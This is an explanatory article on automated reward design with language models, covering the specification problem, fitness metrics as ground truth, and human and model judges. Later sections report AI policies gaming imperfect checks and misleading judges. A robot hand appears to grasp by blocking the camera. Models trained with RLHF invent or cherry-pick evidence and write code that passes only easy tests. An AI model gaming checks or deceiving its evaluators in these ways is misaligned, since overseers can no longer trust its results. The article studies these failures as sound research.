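# Automated reward design and the source of its ground truth

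## Reward functions and the automation of their design

Automated reward design is the use of software, now usually a large language model, to write the reward functions that train other AI systems. A reward function is code, or sometimes a model, that assigns a numerical score to what a system does. Training adjusts the system to make its total score as high as possible. The technique is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying things out and receiving scores.

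A common test task is to make a simulated humanoid robot run. At each step the simulator supplies 108 numbers about the body, including the height and velocity of its torso and the angles of its joints, and a rule called the policy turns them into 21 numbers that drive the joints. Training runs the policy many times, scores each step with the reward function, and shifts the policy towards actions that led to higher total scores. The official description of the task is "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible."

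In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, write a reward for this task and then revise it in response to a person's plain-language comments. The first version rewarded forward velocity, the obvious choice, and deducted points for wasted energy, strained joints and falling over. The robot learned a kind of forward squat jump. GPT-4 then added rewards for alternating the legs and keeping the torso upright, and a penalty for having both feet off the ground, which was odd because human runners leave the ground at every stride. The robot learned a duck walk, alternating its legs with its torso very low. After GPT-4 added terms for height, the robot hopped on one foot. The next revision dropped the penalty for a low torso, and the person had to ask GPT-4 to restore it.

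The person already knew what running looks like. The intended behaviour is what the people commissioning a system want it to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. The specification problem is the difficulty of describing that behaviour so that optimising the description produces it. Nobody had told GPT-4 that running excludes hopping on one foot, because people rarely need to tell each other this.

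### Why rewards are hard to write by hand

Experts also have trouble designing reward functions. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. Ma and colleagues, citing the same survey, add that 89% considered their rewards suboptimal. The sample is small, but Booth and colleagues also cite a review of research on autonomous driving in which every publication surveyed reported designing rewards by trial and error.

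In the standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise that a reward should express "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Taken literally, this advice leads to a sparse reward, such as 1 for success and 0 for everything else. A policy that starts out more or less random may almost never succeed, so its scores provide little information for training. Designers therefore add rewards for intermediate steps, a practice known as shaping, but each added reward could encourage the wrong behavior.

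Booth and colleagues studied how reward design goes wrong by watching 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, design a reward for a small problem. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and the true score is the number of steps, out of 200, that it spends not hungry. The reward function has only four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, yet 53% of the participants submitted a reward whose optimal policy did not match the task.

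One of them gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and 1 for being neither. As a ranking of how pleasant each state is, this looks reasonable. But training does not maximise the reward of single states. It maximises the return, the discounted sum

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking can collect 0.3 over and over without ever crossing the grid to eat, and under these four numbers that is its best policy. Most participants (83%) set their numbers by ranking the states in this way. Only 30% remarked on how rewards accumulate.

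Even a reward that encodes the task correctly may work with one training set-up and fail with another. In separate experiments, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards for the same grid problem and ranked the rewards by true score. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking (the rank correlation was 0.07). One reward led to between 5,000 and 20,000 fed steps over all of training with a discount factor of 0.99, and to between 87,000 and 102,000 with 0.8.

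The problem remains when the reward is learned from data instead of written. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) shows that a learned reward can have low error on its data and still produce a policy far worse than the best available, mainly because during training the policy moves into situations the data covered poorly.

### The reward design problem

If a reward can be judged only by what training makes of it, the judging needs a separate score. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, supplied one by borrowing from evolution. Natural selection favours reproductive success, but an animal learns from nearer things, such as the taste of food or the pleasure of exploring. The framework accordingly has two functions. The reward function drives an agent's learning during its life. The fitness function, F, scores the whole history of that life. The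 optimal reward function is the one whose agent achieves the highest expected fitness:

r* = arg max E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of an agent that learns from reward r in an environment drawn from a given set, and the maximum is over all the reward functions under consideration.

Later work on language models states the problem more compactly, as a tuple (M, ℛ, π, F):

- M is the world without any reward: the possible states, the possible actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state.
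- ℛ is the space of candidate reward functions. Adding one member, R, to M yields a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form of a reinforcement learning task.
- π is the policy that results from training on R in that world.
- F is the fitness metric, which gives any policy a single number. The designer can submit a policy and read off its score, and needs no other access to F.

A solution is a reward R whose trained policy scores highest on F.

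The best choice of R can differ from F, as Singh, Lewis and Barto found in the grid problem that Booth's team later adapted. Fitness there counted only steps without hunger, regardless of thirst. Yet the best of 3,240 candidate rewards penalised thirst, giving −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry alone. Every reward that beat the best purely hunger-based one also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal. Fitness peaked at a difference of 0.04, and rewards that made quenched thirst too attractive kept the agent drinking when it should have been eating.

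In a follow-up paper, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) put agents in a world where food came in boxes that stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of an agent's life. The best reward encouraged opening the boxes even while they were empty, because agents that had practised opening them could eat as soon as food appeared. The optimal reward can never do worse than one that copies fitness directly, since the direct copy is among the candidates.

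Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a reward that differs from the designer's goal can do better because the agent is limited. They built a bird-like agent that hunts for worms in three dead-end corridors and cannot see a worm until it is standing on it. When its reward was the designer's goal, 1 per worm, the agent ate about 0.000009 worms per step, far fewer than an agent moving at random (0.006). Adding a reward for actions it had not tried recently raised the figure to 0.0745. When the worm was visible and the agent could plan at least eight steps ahead, which is as far as that world requires, the designer's goal worked as well as any other reward. The three researchers conjecture that a different reward has no advantage for an agent without limits.

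Reading a reward is therefore a poor way to check it. In a task that counts only eating, the best available reward included a thirst penalty, which looks like a mistake. Resemblance to the goal is weak evidence that a reward is good, so rewards have to be judged by F.

### Rewards from a written description

Researchers were automating the search for reward functions well before language models could write code. Singh and his co-authors tested every one of their candidates. Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, evolved reward functions that let agents learn better than they did from the task's natural reward.

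What language models added is a task that arrives in words. Ma and colleagues call the new version the reward generation problem. The world M comes as code, the task comes as a string of text, and the aim is to output reward code R that maximises

F(A(R))

where A is the training procedure. Reading from the inside out: a language model writes R, A turns R into a trained policy, and F gives that policy a score. The presence of A reflects the finding that a reward works only with a particular way of training, and it also makes the search expensive, because judging one candidate takes a training run. Eureka, the system that Ma's team built, uses the scores to decide which rewards GPT-4 should revise.

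The definition takes the metric F as given, separately from the text, and does not require the two to agree. For the humanoid, the text specifies running, but F is the distance gained since the previous step, which is effectively forward speed. A squat jump and a run at the same speed therefore get the same score. Ma's team acknowledge that their method needs a metric that people can easily define, and they give "running in a stable gait" as an example of behaviour that is hard to express mathematically.

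Two years later, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) made this point more strongly in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, where they trained agents for a racing video game. They argue that designing a fitness metric can be as difficult as designing the reward it is meant to rank. For example, most people understand the instruction to "win races while maintaining good sportsmanship", but few could turn it into a formula. Sometimes F exists only in the user's mind, and even there it is unfinished, because users refine their idea of a good agent by watching imperfect ones.

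Automating reward design still requires a specification of success, which can come from several sources. Designers may write a fitness metric in advance. They may have a person or a model rate or compare what the trained policies do. They may use the task prompt to tell the reward-writing model what the system should do, and let the model work out what would count as success. For problems in mathematics and programming, they can often use a formal test, such as an answer key, a suite of software tests or a proof checker. Many systems combine these sources.

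### Two senses of "ground truth"

Papers on reward design use "ground truth" to mean either the reference that a method checks against, without checking the reference itself, or what the people involved actually wanted. *Eureka* calls F the "ground-truth metric", which is correct in the first sense because every score in the search comes from F. It also says that F "may not fully align with human intent", which would make no sense if ground truth meant the intent itself. *Reward Function Design*, a forum post, uses the term even more loosely, applying "ground-truth reward function" to the reward used in training, as opposed to the agent's learned estimate of it.

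The two senses of "ground truth" can disagree about which robot runs better, as they did for the humanoid. Ma's team showed 20 students, none of them involved in the research, two videos in random order. One robot had learned from the reward that scored best on F, the other from the reward that GPT-4 had revised in response to a person's comments. A large majority preferred the second robot, although it ran a bit slower. They chose the worse runner as measured by F, but the better one if the truth is what people meant by running. From here on, "ground truth" means only the reference that a method takes as correct, and "intended behaviour" means what people wanted.

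The gap between them would matter less if something outside the method could reveal it. Independent grounding is a check that can do this. It must bear on the intended behaviour, and it must not derive from the thing it checks or share that thing's errors.

A check can meet some of these and fail the rest. Recomputing the humanoid's speed from its raw positions would catch a coding mistake in F, but it tests only speed, and the doubt was about running. Scoring a policy with the same reward that trained it fails because the check derives from what it is checking. A metric that a language model produces by paraphrasing its own reward code fails for the same reason, though this is harder to notice. Shared errors are even harder to notice. Two judges who watch the same side-on video may both miss a lurch visible only from the front, even if neither has heard the other's opinion, and their agreement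 then adds very little evidence.

The person who objected to the squat jump did better on all three counts. The objection concerned running, it did not come from the reward code, and a human observer is unlikely to overlook a gait for the same reason that a velocity formula does. This justifies correcting that reward, but it doesn't show that the person's judgement is reliable in general. Someone might want to check that judgement too, and the same question would apply to the new check. One way to avoid these checks is to use an operational definition, which defines a concept by the procedure that measures it. If "running" means a high score on F, a fast enough squat jump counts as running and no one needs to watch the video.

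## The fitness metric that ranks generated rewards

Eureka, the 2023 system that most later work on automated reward design builds on or competes with, uses the fitness metric F for two purposes. During the search, it uses F to select which of GPT-4's rewards to keep. Afterwards, Eureka's developers use F to compare the results with the work of human experts. If F omits something that people care about, neither step will reveal the omission.

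### How Eureka searches

The search starts by prompting GPT-4 with the task description and an excerpt from the simulator's source code, which a script trims to the part that computes what the robot observes. GPT-4 needs this code because a reward function can refer only to variables that the simulator exposes. The rest of the prompt, which is the same for every task, asks for Python code that returns the total reward and each of its components, and gives general advice about scaling.

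GPT-4 independently writes 16 candidate rewards from this prompt. Some of them crash, but in every environment Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 ran. Each working candidate trains a policy in a single run, and F scores that policy.

The best candidate then goes back to GPT-4 with a written summary of its training, a step called reward reflection. The summary lists the values of F and every reward component at intervals during training. F alone would show that a reward had failed but not why, which the components often show. If a component hardly changes, training has not managed to improve it, and the prompt suggests rescaling, rewriting or dropping it. If one is far larger than the others, GPT-4 should scale it down. If the success rate stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole function. When the researchers cut the summary down to F alone, the average normalised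 score on one set of nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

GPT-4 then writes 16 revisions of the winner, and the cycle continues for five rounds, producing 80 candidates. GPT-4 sees only the latest winner each time, while Eureka separately keeps the best reward found so far. The researchers ran the search five times for each task, in case a run got stuck, for a total of 400 candidates. Revision seems to help, since two rounds of 16 produced better rewards than 32 first attempts.

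### Better than experts, as measured by F

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine of the tasks came with the Isaac Gym simulator, including balancing a pole and hovering a quadcopter. The other 20 came from a benchmark in which a pair of robotic hands performs tasks such as opening scissors and stacking blocks. Eureka's rewards beat the ones written by the tasks' designers on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%.

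The normalised score puts tasks with different units on one scale:

score = (Method − Sparse) / |Human − Sparse|

Each term is the score on F of policies trained on a different reward: the expert's reward for "Human", F itself for "Sparse", and the reward under test for "Method". A task's score is 0 when the reward under test does no better than F itself, and a score of 1 normally means that it matches the expert's reward. Before averaging, the researchers limited each task's score to between 0 and 3, because Eureka did so much better than both alternatives on several tasks that those tasks would have dominated the average.

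This comparison partly favoured the experts, because Eureka had to use training settings that suited the human-written rewards. But it also favoured Eureka, which had already selected its rewards by their scores on F, the metric used in the comparison. The experts may have been aiming partly at things that F does not measure, such as smooth movement, and they got no credit for those.

The final scores come from five new training runs, which average out any luck that helped a candidate rank first on its single earlier run. But F scores the new runs too, so more runs would not correct an error in F.

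On the Isaac Gym tasks, most of Eureka's rewards also correlated only weakly with the human ones, and the correlation was lower on harder tasks. A few were negatively correlated and still scored much better. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that Eureka can discover counterintuitive principles of reward design. That is plausible, given that a thirst penalty turned out to be the best way to train an agent whose only goal was eating. But we would also expect a low correlation if the search had found ways of raising F that an expert would have ruled out. The correlations fit both explanations, so someone has to look at what the robots do to tell which is right.

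Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, ran Eureka with a newer model, GPT-5, on a task in which a humanoid should walk up behind a package, keep contact with it and push it to a target. The robot threw or kicked the package there instead, which counted as a success because the benchmark checks only whether the task's goal is met. Over four whole-body tasks of this kind, Eureka's policies had a success rate of 0.52 and an average rating of 0.47 for following the instruction. GPT-4.1 gave the ratings after watching videos, and the next section discusses such judges. The two numbers are on different scales, so the small difference between them means little. The package task gives clearer evidence, because one policy from a rival system that Lee and colleagues had built delivered the package every time but was rated only 0.30 for leaning on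 the box with the robot's torso.

There are two reasons not to make too much of this gap between success and obedience. First, Eureka scored 0.87 on both measures on 12 simpler tabletop tasks, so the gap does not always appear. Second, the benchmark came without written instructions for the whole-body tasks, so Lee and colleagues wrote them. The requirement to keep contact with the package is therefore theirs, and the people who wrote the success test may not have cared how the package got there.

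Eureka reports a similar gap in the study where 20 students mostly preferred the slower of two running humanoids, even though the faster one learned from the best reward the full search found. For the slower one, GPT-4 wrote only one reward per round, and a person replaced the training statistics with casual remarks that required no knowledge of reinforcement learning. One task and one pair of videos can't show how often F and human preferences disagree. They do show that a person's remarks on a handful of attempts can lead to a gait people prefer over one produced by a large search on a metric that measures only speed. Ma and colleagues also point out that many open-ended tasks may have no F.

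### The metrics as specifications

The appendix to *Eureka* prints the description of each task next to the code for F. For some tasks the two fit well. Balancing a pole means keeping it up, and F is how long it stays up. Several of the two-handed tasks fit less well:

| Task | What the description asks for | What F tests | What else could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | Hold a kettle in one hand and a bucket in the other, and pour the water into the bucket | The kettle's spout is within 0.05 of the bucket | Holding the spout near the bucket without pouring |
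| Bottle cap | Open the bottle with two hands so that the cap does not fall | A distance, presumably between cap and bottle, is above 0.03 | Pulling the cap off and dropping it |
| Cup | Hold and swing a two-handled cup with both hands | The cup is within 0.785 radians (45°) of a target angle | Turning the cup with one hand |
| Grasp and place | Pick up an object and put it into a bucket | The object is within 0.2 of the bucket | Leaving the object beside the bucket |
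| Push blocks | Push two blocks to their goals | Full marks if both arrive, half marks if only the left one does | (Moving only the right block earns nothing) |

The simulator represents the water in the kettle as many small balls. A test could have counted how many ended up in the bucket, but the printed metric doesn't use the balls. The humanoid's speed metric also leaves out part of the task, as the squat jump showed.

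None of this proves that Eureka's robots cheated. GPT-4 had read the description, and its reward for the kettle may well have encouraged tipping. Physics also enforces some of what a metric omits. For example, an object that has to get from one fixed hand to another may have to travel through the air. But F does not favor a reward that teaches pouring over one that teaches the robot to hold the spout in place. If holding the spout in place is easier to learn, the second reward will tend to win. The success rates in the paper are averages of F, so they don't show which behavior the robot learned.

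Benchmark designers have good reasons to write tests like these. A distance threshold takes little compute to check, gives the same answer every time and applies equally to all competing methods. A loose test may not matter much for ranking training algorithms that all use the same expert reward, but it matters more when a search picks, from hundreds of rewards, the one that passes the test most often.

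The names of all four door tasks contradict their printed descriptions. In the descriptions, DoorCloseInward and DoorCloseOutward involve opening a closed door, while DoorOpenInward and DoorOpenOutward involve closing an open one. The success test for DoorOpenInward requires a quantity called "door_handle_dist" to be more than 0.5, and the tests for the other three require it to be less. DoorOpenInward and DoorOpenOutward therefore have opposite tests, though both descriptions involve closing the door, so at least one of those tests must contradict its description. If the distance grows as the door opens, which seems likely, three of the four tests contradict their descriptions.

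These could be misprints, and the code that ran may have been different. If the appendix is accurate, GPT-4 received the descriptions word for word, so it would have been told to open the door while the metric gave credit for closing it. F alone determines which rewards are kept, and the prompt includes an instruction to rewrite any reward whose success rate stays near zero, so a reward for closing the door would be selected over one for opening it.

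### Selecting on an imperfect metric

Even a metric with no systematic loophole causes trouble when a search picks the highest score. Some simple arithmetic shows how much.

Suppose each candidate reward produces a policy with a true value V, meaning how well the policy does what people intended. The metric gets this right apart from an error E:

F = V + E

Assume that V and E are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, and that the candidates are independent of one another. Measured in standard deviations of V, the standard deviation of F is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 80 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.43 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning candidate's score on F is about 2.43 × 1.41 = 3.4.

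Part of that score is error, because a candidate is more likely to win if the metric happens to flatter it. The expected true value of a candidate with a given score is

expected V = F × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E))

With equal variances the fraction is one half. The winner, with a score of 3.4, has an expected true value of only 1.7. The same calculation for the other sizes of search in Eureka gives:

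| Independent candidates | Winner's score on F | Winner's expected true value | Average true value of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (as in one round) | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 80 (as in one run) | 3.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 400 (as in five runs) | 4.2 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

More search does raise the true value of the winner here, and selecting on a poor metric is much better than picking at random, which would give an average true value of 0. But the winner's score rises twice as fast as its true value, so the score becomes more misleading as the search grows.

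The example assumes equal variance for illustration, and nobody has measured the actual ratio for Eureka's tasks. If the error had half the standard deviation of the true value, the best of 80 would score 2.7 and have a true value of 2.2, a much smaller exaggeration than with equal variance. The error in the example is a lasting difference between F and what people want. It doesn't include luck in a single training run, which the five fresh runs largely remove.

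Other assumptions probably make the example too optimistic. Eureka's first 16 candidates are independent, but the later ones are revisions of a winner. If that winner did well partly by exploiting an error in F, its revisions are likely to inherit the exploit, and later rounds may strengthen it. The example also assumes normally distributed errors, which are rarely very large. Giving full marks to a robot that throws the package is a large error, and if such errors are common enough among the top scores, further searching could add almost nothing to the true value. If F is a pass-or-fail metric, it also cannot rank candidates that pass every time against one another.

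*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores from larger searches. Its system uses a language model in three roles: inventing unusual rewards, making the current best reward more stable, and combining two good rewards. The system keeps the five best rewards found so far in a pool. When the search grew from 20 candidates to 120, the score of a four-legged "ant" robot rose from 6.1 to 8.0, and the success rate at taking the cap off a pen rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On six Isaac Gym tasks, the average normalised score was 2.49, against 1.46 for Eureka with the same language model.

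These gains on F are large, but Chang and colleagues select and evaluate with the same task metrics, so their results correspond to the second column of the table above and leave the third unknown. Two of the three prompts tell the model to avoid reward hacking, which means scoring well on a reward without doing what its designers intended. But admission to the pool depends only on F, so a reward can still be admitted when its policy exploits F itself.

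### Where later systems get their metric

Eureka and R2E took the fitness metric F from benchmarks. Other recent systems get their ground truth elsewhere, building the metric from held-out problems, demonstrations or a list of what matters in a particular field.

#### Success on held-back problems

Eureka's search adds the latest results to GPT-4's prompt but does not change the model itself. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses F to train the reward writer as well. Its system, DERL, works on tasks for language models, including mathematics problems and text-based simulations of household chores and school science.

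The reward writer is a small language model that combines ready-made components with arithmetic. For mathematics there are four components. They check whether the answer is correct, whether it is in the required box, whether the solution contains markers such as "Step 1", and whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the output. The writer proposes several combinations, and each one trains a separate policy on 80% of the training data. F is the share of the remaining 20% that the policy gets right. DERL then compares each combination with the others in its batch,

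advantage = (v − mean of the batch) / standard deviation of the batch

where v is the combination's value of F, and adjusts the writer so that combinations with a positive advantage become more likely.

A reward that checked only for correct answers led to 59.1% on MATH, a standard set of competition problems. Averaging all four components, which a designer might easily have tried, reduced this to 54.9%. The rewards found by two versions of DERL reached 60.5% and 60.9%. The gains were larger for household chores of a kind absent from training, where the simple reward led to a success rate of 29.7% and the two versions of DERL reached 65.0% and 76.4%. So a metric can reveal a mistake in a reward that looks sensible, and it helps a great deal that F does not derive from the reward.

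The final test used problems that were not part of the search. This is a better safeguard than Eureka's, because it shows that the reward works beyond the problems it was selected on. But success still means that the answer matches the key or that the simulated environment registers the task as complete. Cheng and colleagues assume that these checks are correct and that their components include whatever a good reward needs. If a check accepted right answers reached by bad reasoning, it would do so in both the search and the final test. DERL could even make such an error last longer, since F now affects how the writer generates rewards as well as which reward is chosen.

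#### Distance from an expert

When nobody can write a test, somebody may still be able to demonstrate the task. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier learns to tell an expert's behaviour from the policy's, and the policy gets rewards for actions that look like the expert's. For any situation and action, the classifier estimates

x = log(ρ_E / ρ_π)

where ρ_E is how often the expert does this and ρ_π is how often the policy does. A further function turns x into a reward. Researchers used to derive this function from theory, and Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, had a language model search for a better one.

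They evaluated 200 candidates in three hours on a small version of the game *Space Invaders*. F was the Wasserstein distance between the trained policy's behaviour and the expert's, roughly the least total movement needed to turn one collection of situations and actions into the other. Smaller was better. The winning function was

r(x) = 0.5 × sigmoid(x) × (tanh(x) + 1)

which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and gives almost nothing for behaviour that looks random. It reduced the distance to the expert by 20% compared with the best existing function, and it raised the game score by 12.5%.

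The researchers did not use the game score to choose the function, so it gave them a second measure that could have conflicted with F. The function also did well in most of the other games and robot simulations they tried. This is stronger evidence than a further improvement in F would have been.

The two measures are related, though, because the "expert" was a trained policy. Chirra and colleagues recorded ten successful demonstrations from a policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, so the simulator's own reward had already determined what expert behaviour looked like. If people had given the demonstrations, they would have been the source of the ground truth. Either way, the method assumes that the expert did what people wanted, that ten demonstrations cover enough of the expert's behaviour, and that the distance gives the most weight to the differences that matter most. Chirra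 and colleagues note that their method can inherit bias from the expert's data.

Another drawback of using imitation as the standard is that a policy has to behave differently from the expert to outscore it, and F penalizes that difference. Policies trained with the new function did outscore the expert in one setting of the game *Asterix*, scoring 1.33 on a scale where the expert scores 1.

#### A list of navigation metrics

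A robot crossing a crowded room should reach its destination without hitting anyone or making people uncomfortable. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) measures this with seven metrics: the rates of success, collisions and timeouts, the time taken, the path length, the average closest distance to a person, and the intrusion time ratio, which is the share of time the robot spends where people are about to walk.

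Training a policy for every candidate reward would take a lot of compute, so EvoNav first screens the candidates on 1,000 recorded trajectories. A fixed rule ranks the trajectories by success, then progress, then collisions, and a candidate does well if it ranks them in a similar order. The candidates that do well go through short training runs and then full ones, and a language model revises each reward based on the metrics.

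The researchers compared the result with CrowdNav++, an existing navigation system with a hand-designed reward. EvoNav used the same policy architecture, so the reward was the main difference. These are the figures for simulated crowds in which people vary in speed and size and sometimes change direction:

| Metric | CrowdNav++ | EvoNav |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 89.35% | 93.22% |
| Collision rate | 7.88% | 4.47% |
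| Timeout rate | 2.77% | 2.31% |
| Path length | 21.31 | 20.38 |
| Intrusion time ratio | 4.18 | 7.71 |
| Average closest distance to a person | 0.44 | 0.42 |

The robot arrives more often and hits fewer people, but it spends nearly twice as much time in their way. With more predictable crowds, the intrusion ratio almost tripled, from 3.06 to 8.89. Eureka and CARD, two other automated methods, also raised the ratio above 7 in both settings, so the increase is not unique to EvoNav. Zhao and colleagues illustrate their results with a scene in which the robot keeps well away from groups of people, but on average it intruded more.

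Whether this robot is better depends on how many intrusions are worth one avoided collision. The researchers label success, collisions and timeouts as the main metrics and the rest as secondary, which suggests an order of importance but not how much one metric is worth relative to another. The simulation provides little guidance either, because the simulated people react to each other but never to the robot, so none of them step aside or get annoyed.

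Zhao and colleagues chose the metrics for EvoNav, but they left it to the language model to weigh them all and rank the candidates. The last stage of the search lowered the collision rate from 5.85% to 4.47% and raised the timeout rate from 1.35% to 2.31%. Many people would accept that trade, but no formula in the method requires it.

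## Human and model judges in place of a metric

People who cannot write a formula for good driving can usually say which of two drives they prefer. Several systems for automated reward design rely on this ability. They replace the fitness metric F with a judge, a person or model that rates or compares behaviour, to decide which rewards to keep.

### Turning preferences into fitness

Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) took the fitness scores in *REvolve* from people's preferences. They tested the system on three simulated tasks: driving a car through a neighbourhood, making a humanoid run, and opening a door with a robotic hand.

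GPT-4 writes 16 rewards per generation, and each is used to train a policy. Ten people then watch pairs of video clips, each 30 to 40 seconds long, and pick the one they prefer or declare a tie. Each person judges 20 pairs per generation, so a search of seven generations takes 1,400 comparisons.

REvolve turns these choices into numbers with the Elo system, best known for ranking chess players. Every policy starts with a score of 1500. Before policy A meets policy B, the expected result for A is

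E = 1 / (1 + 10^((σ_B − σ_A)/400))

where σ_A and σ_B are their current scores. Afterwards A's score changes by 32 × (result − E), with a result of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Between two policies with equal scores, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. If A starts 100 points ahead, E is 0.64, so a win brings A only 11.5 points and a defeat costs 20.5.

The resulting score is the policy's fitness. REvolve divides its rewards into 13 groups so that the search does not settle on one design too early. A new reward survives if it scores at least the average of its group. GPT-4 then alters one component of a surviving reward or combines components from two. The judges also tick boxes for aspects of the behaviour that they liked or that need work, and REvolve gives these to GPT-4 as text to guide how it rewrites the rewards.

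A new group of judges compared the best policy from each method, with these Elo scores:

| Source of the policy | Driving | Humanoid | Opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve with human judges | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve with a coded metric | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka with human judges | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka with a coded metric | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
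| Expert's reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

REvolve is rated 11 points below the human driver, so by the Elo formula, judges would prefer the human only about 52% of the time.

REvolve scored higher on the coded metrics when human judges guided its search than when it searched on those metrics directly. This result is more interesting than approval from other people, which would be expected of a search guided by human preferences. The coded metrics had no part in choosing the rewards in the human-judged version, so they provide an independent check on it. The evidence is thin, however, because training took so much compute that Hazra and colleagues ran each method only twice.

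Elo scores are also purely relative. If all 16 cars in the first generation drive badly, one of them still ranks first, and scores from two separate searches aren't comparable until someone pairs policies from one directly against policies from the other.

The judges can also assess only what the clips show. When the researchers used the best driving reward to train a new policy in heavier traffic, the car lasted an average of 135 out of 1,000 steps, while a human driver completed all 1,000. They suspect the policy's vision sometimes missed oncoming cars. A judge watching half a minute of driving on quieter streets would see little sign of that problem.

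Part of the specification also came from GPT-4's prompt, which described the goal as smooth driving without crashes, close to the centre of the road, at 9.0 to 10.5 metres per second. The human judges were therefore choosing among rewards already written to meet a fairly detailed target. Every version of the system used this prompt, so it does not explain why human judges helped.

### How judges get fooled

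In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on people's choices between short video clips. One robot, a hand meant to grasp an object, learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. Training rewarded whatever people preferred, and they preferred clips that looked like a grasp, though a second camera could have exposed the mistake.

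A version of this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became a standard way to train language models. People rate a language model's outputs, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings, and training then adjusts the language model to maximise the reward model's score. People who judge text are often limited by time or knowledge.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this kind of training makes wrong answers harder to catch. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for its answer. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own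 tests. The right answers came from people who had worked without a time limit.

After RLHF, the judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, although the outputs were hardly more correct. The judges also became worse at judging:

| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | All verdicts mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
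| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

With the first reward model, the judges ended up doing worse than chance, although they earned twice as much for a correct verdict. The trained models invented evidence or cherry-picked it from the stories. Their programs were harder to read and often passed simple tests while failing harder ones. This pattern of test results follows from the reward, which went to programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. Wen and colleagues chose that rule to imitate human judges, because they had noticed in a pilot that people check a program with two or three easy tests.

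The story experiments have a serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code and found that the reward models never received the stories, so they could score how convincing an argument sounded but not whether it was true. The model being trained received only the first 482 tokens (words or parts of words) of stories that average about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, this was too little to answer 86–88% of the questions, so on those the model could only guess and argue convincingly for its guess.

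Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full stories and switching to a newer base model that reasoned step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full text accounts for most of the gain. They did not repeat the human study or the other story experiment. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task are also cut short, a milder version of the same fault.

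The original team told the critics that they had left out the story deliberately, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole text either. The human results still hold for the models that people judged. They show that a model trained to please a judge that cannot check the facts can go on to fool people who can, at least when those people are in a hurry. But the study is much weaker evidence of how often RLHF has this effect when the reward model has the facts, and the one rerun is evidence against it. The grasping hand fits this reading, since its judges could not see depth.

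Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on user feedback. In the experiments reported in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. It also increased the frequency of all four kinds of misleading language under study, including weasel words and unverified claims. These results do not show that the misleading language caused the higher ratings.

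### A racing game without a metric

A human judge who watches every candidate soon becomes the slowest part of an automated search. For their *Gran Turismo* agents, Michel Ma and colleagues therefore split the judging between a model that compares the agents and a person who comments only on the winner. The agents' task was to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". The researchers kept this sentence vague to avoid introducing their own ideas about what a good reward looks like.

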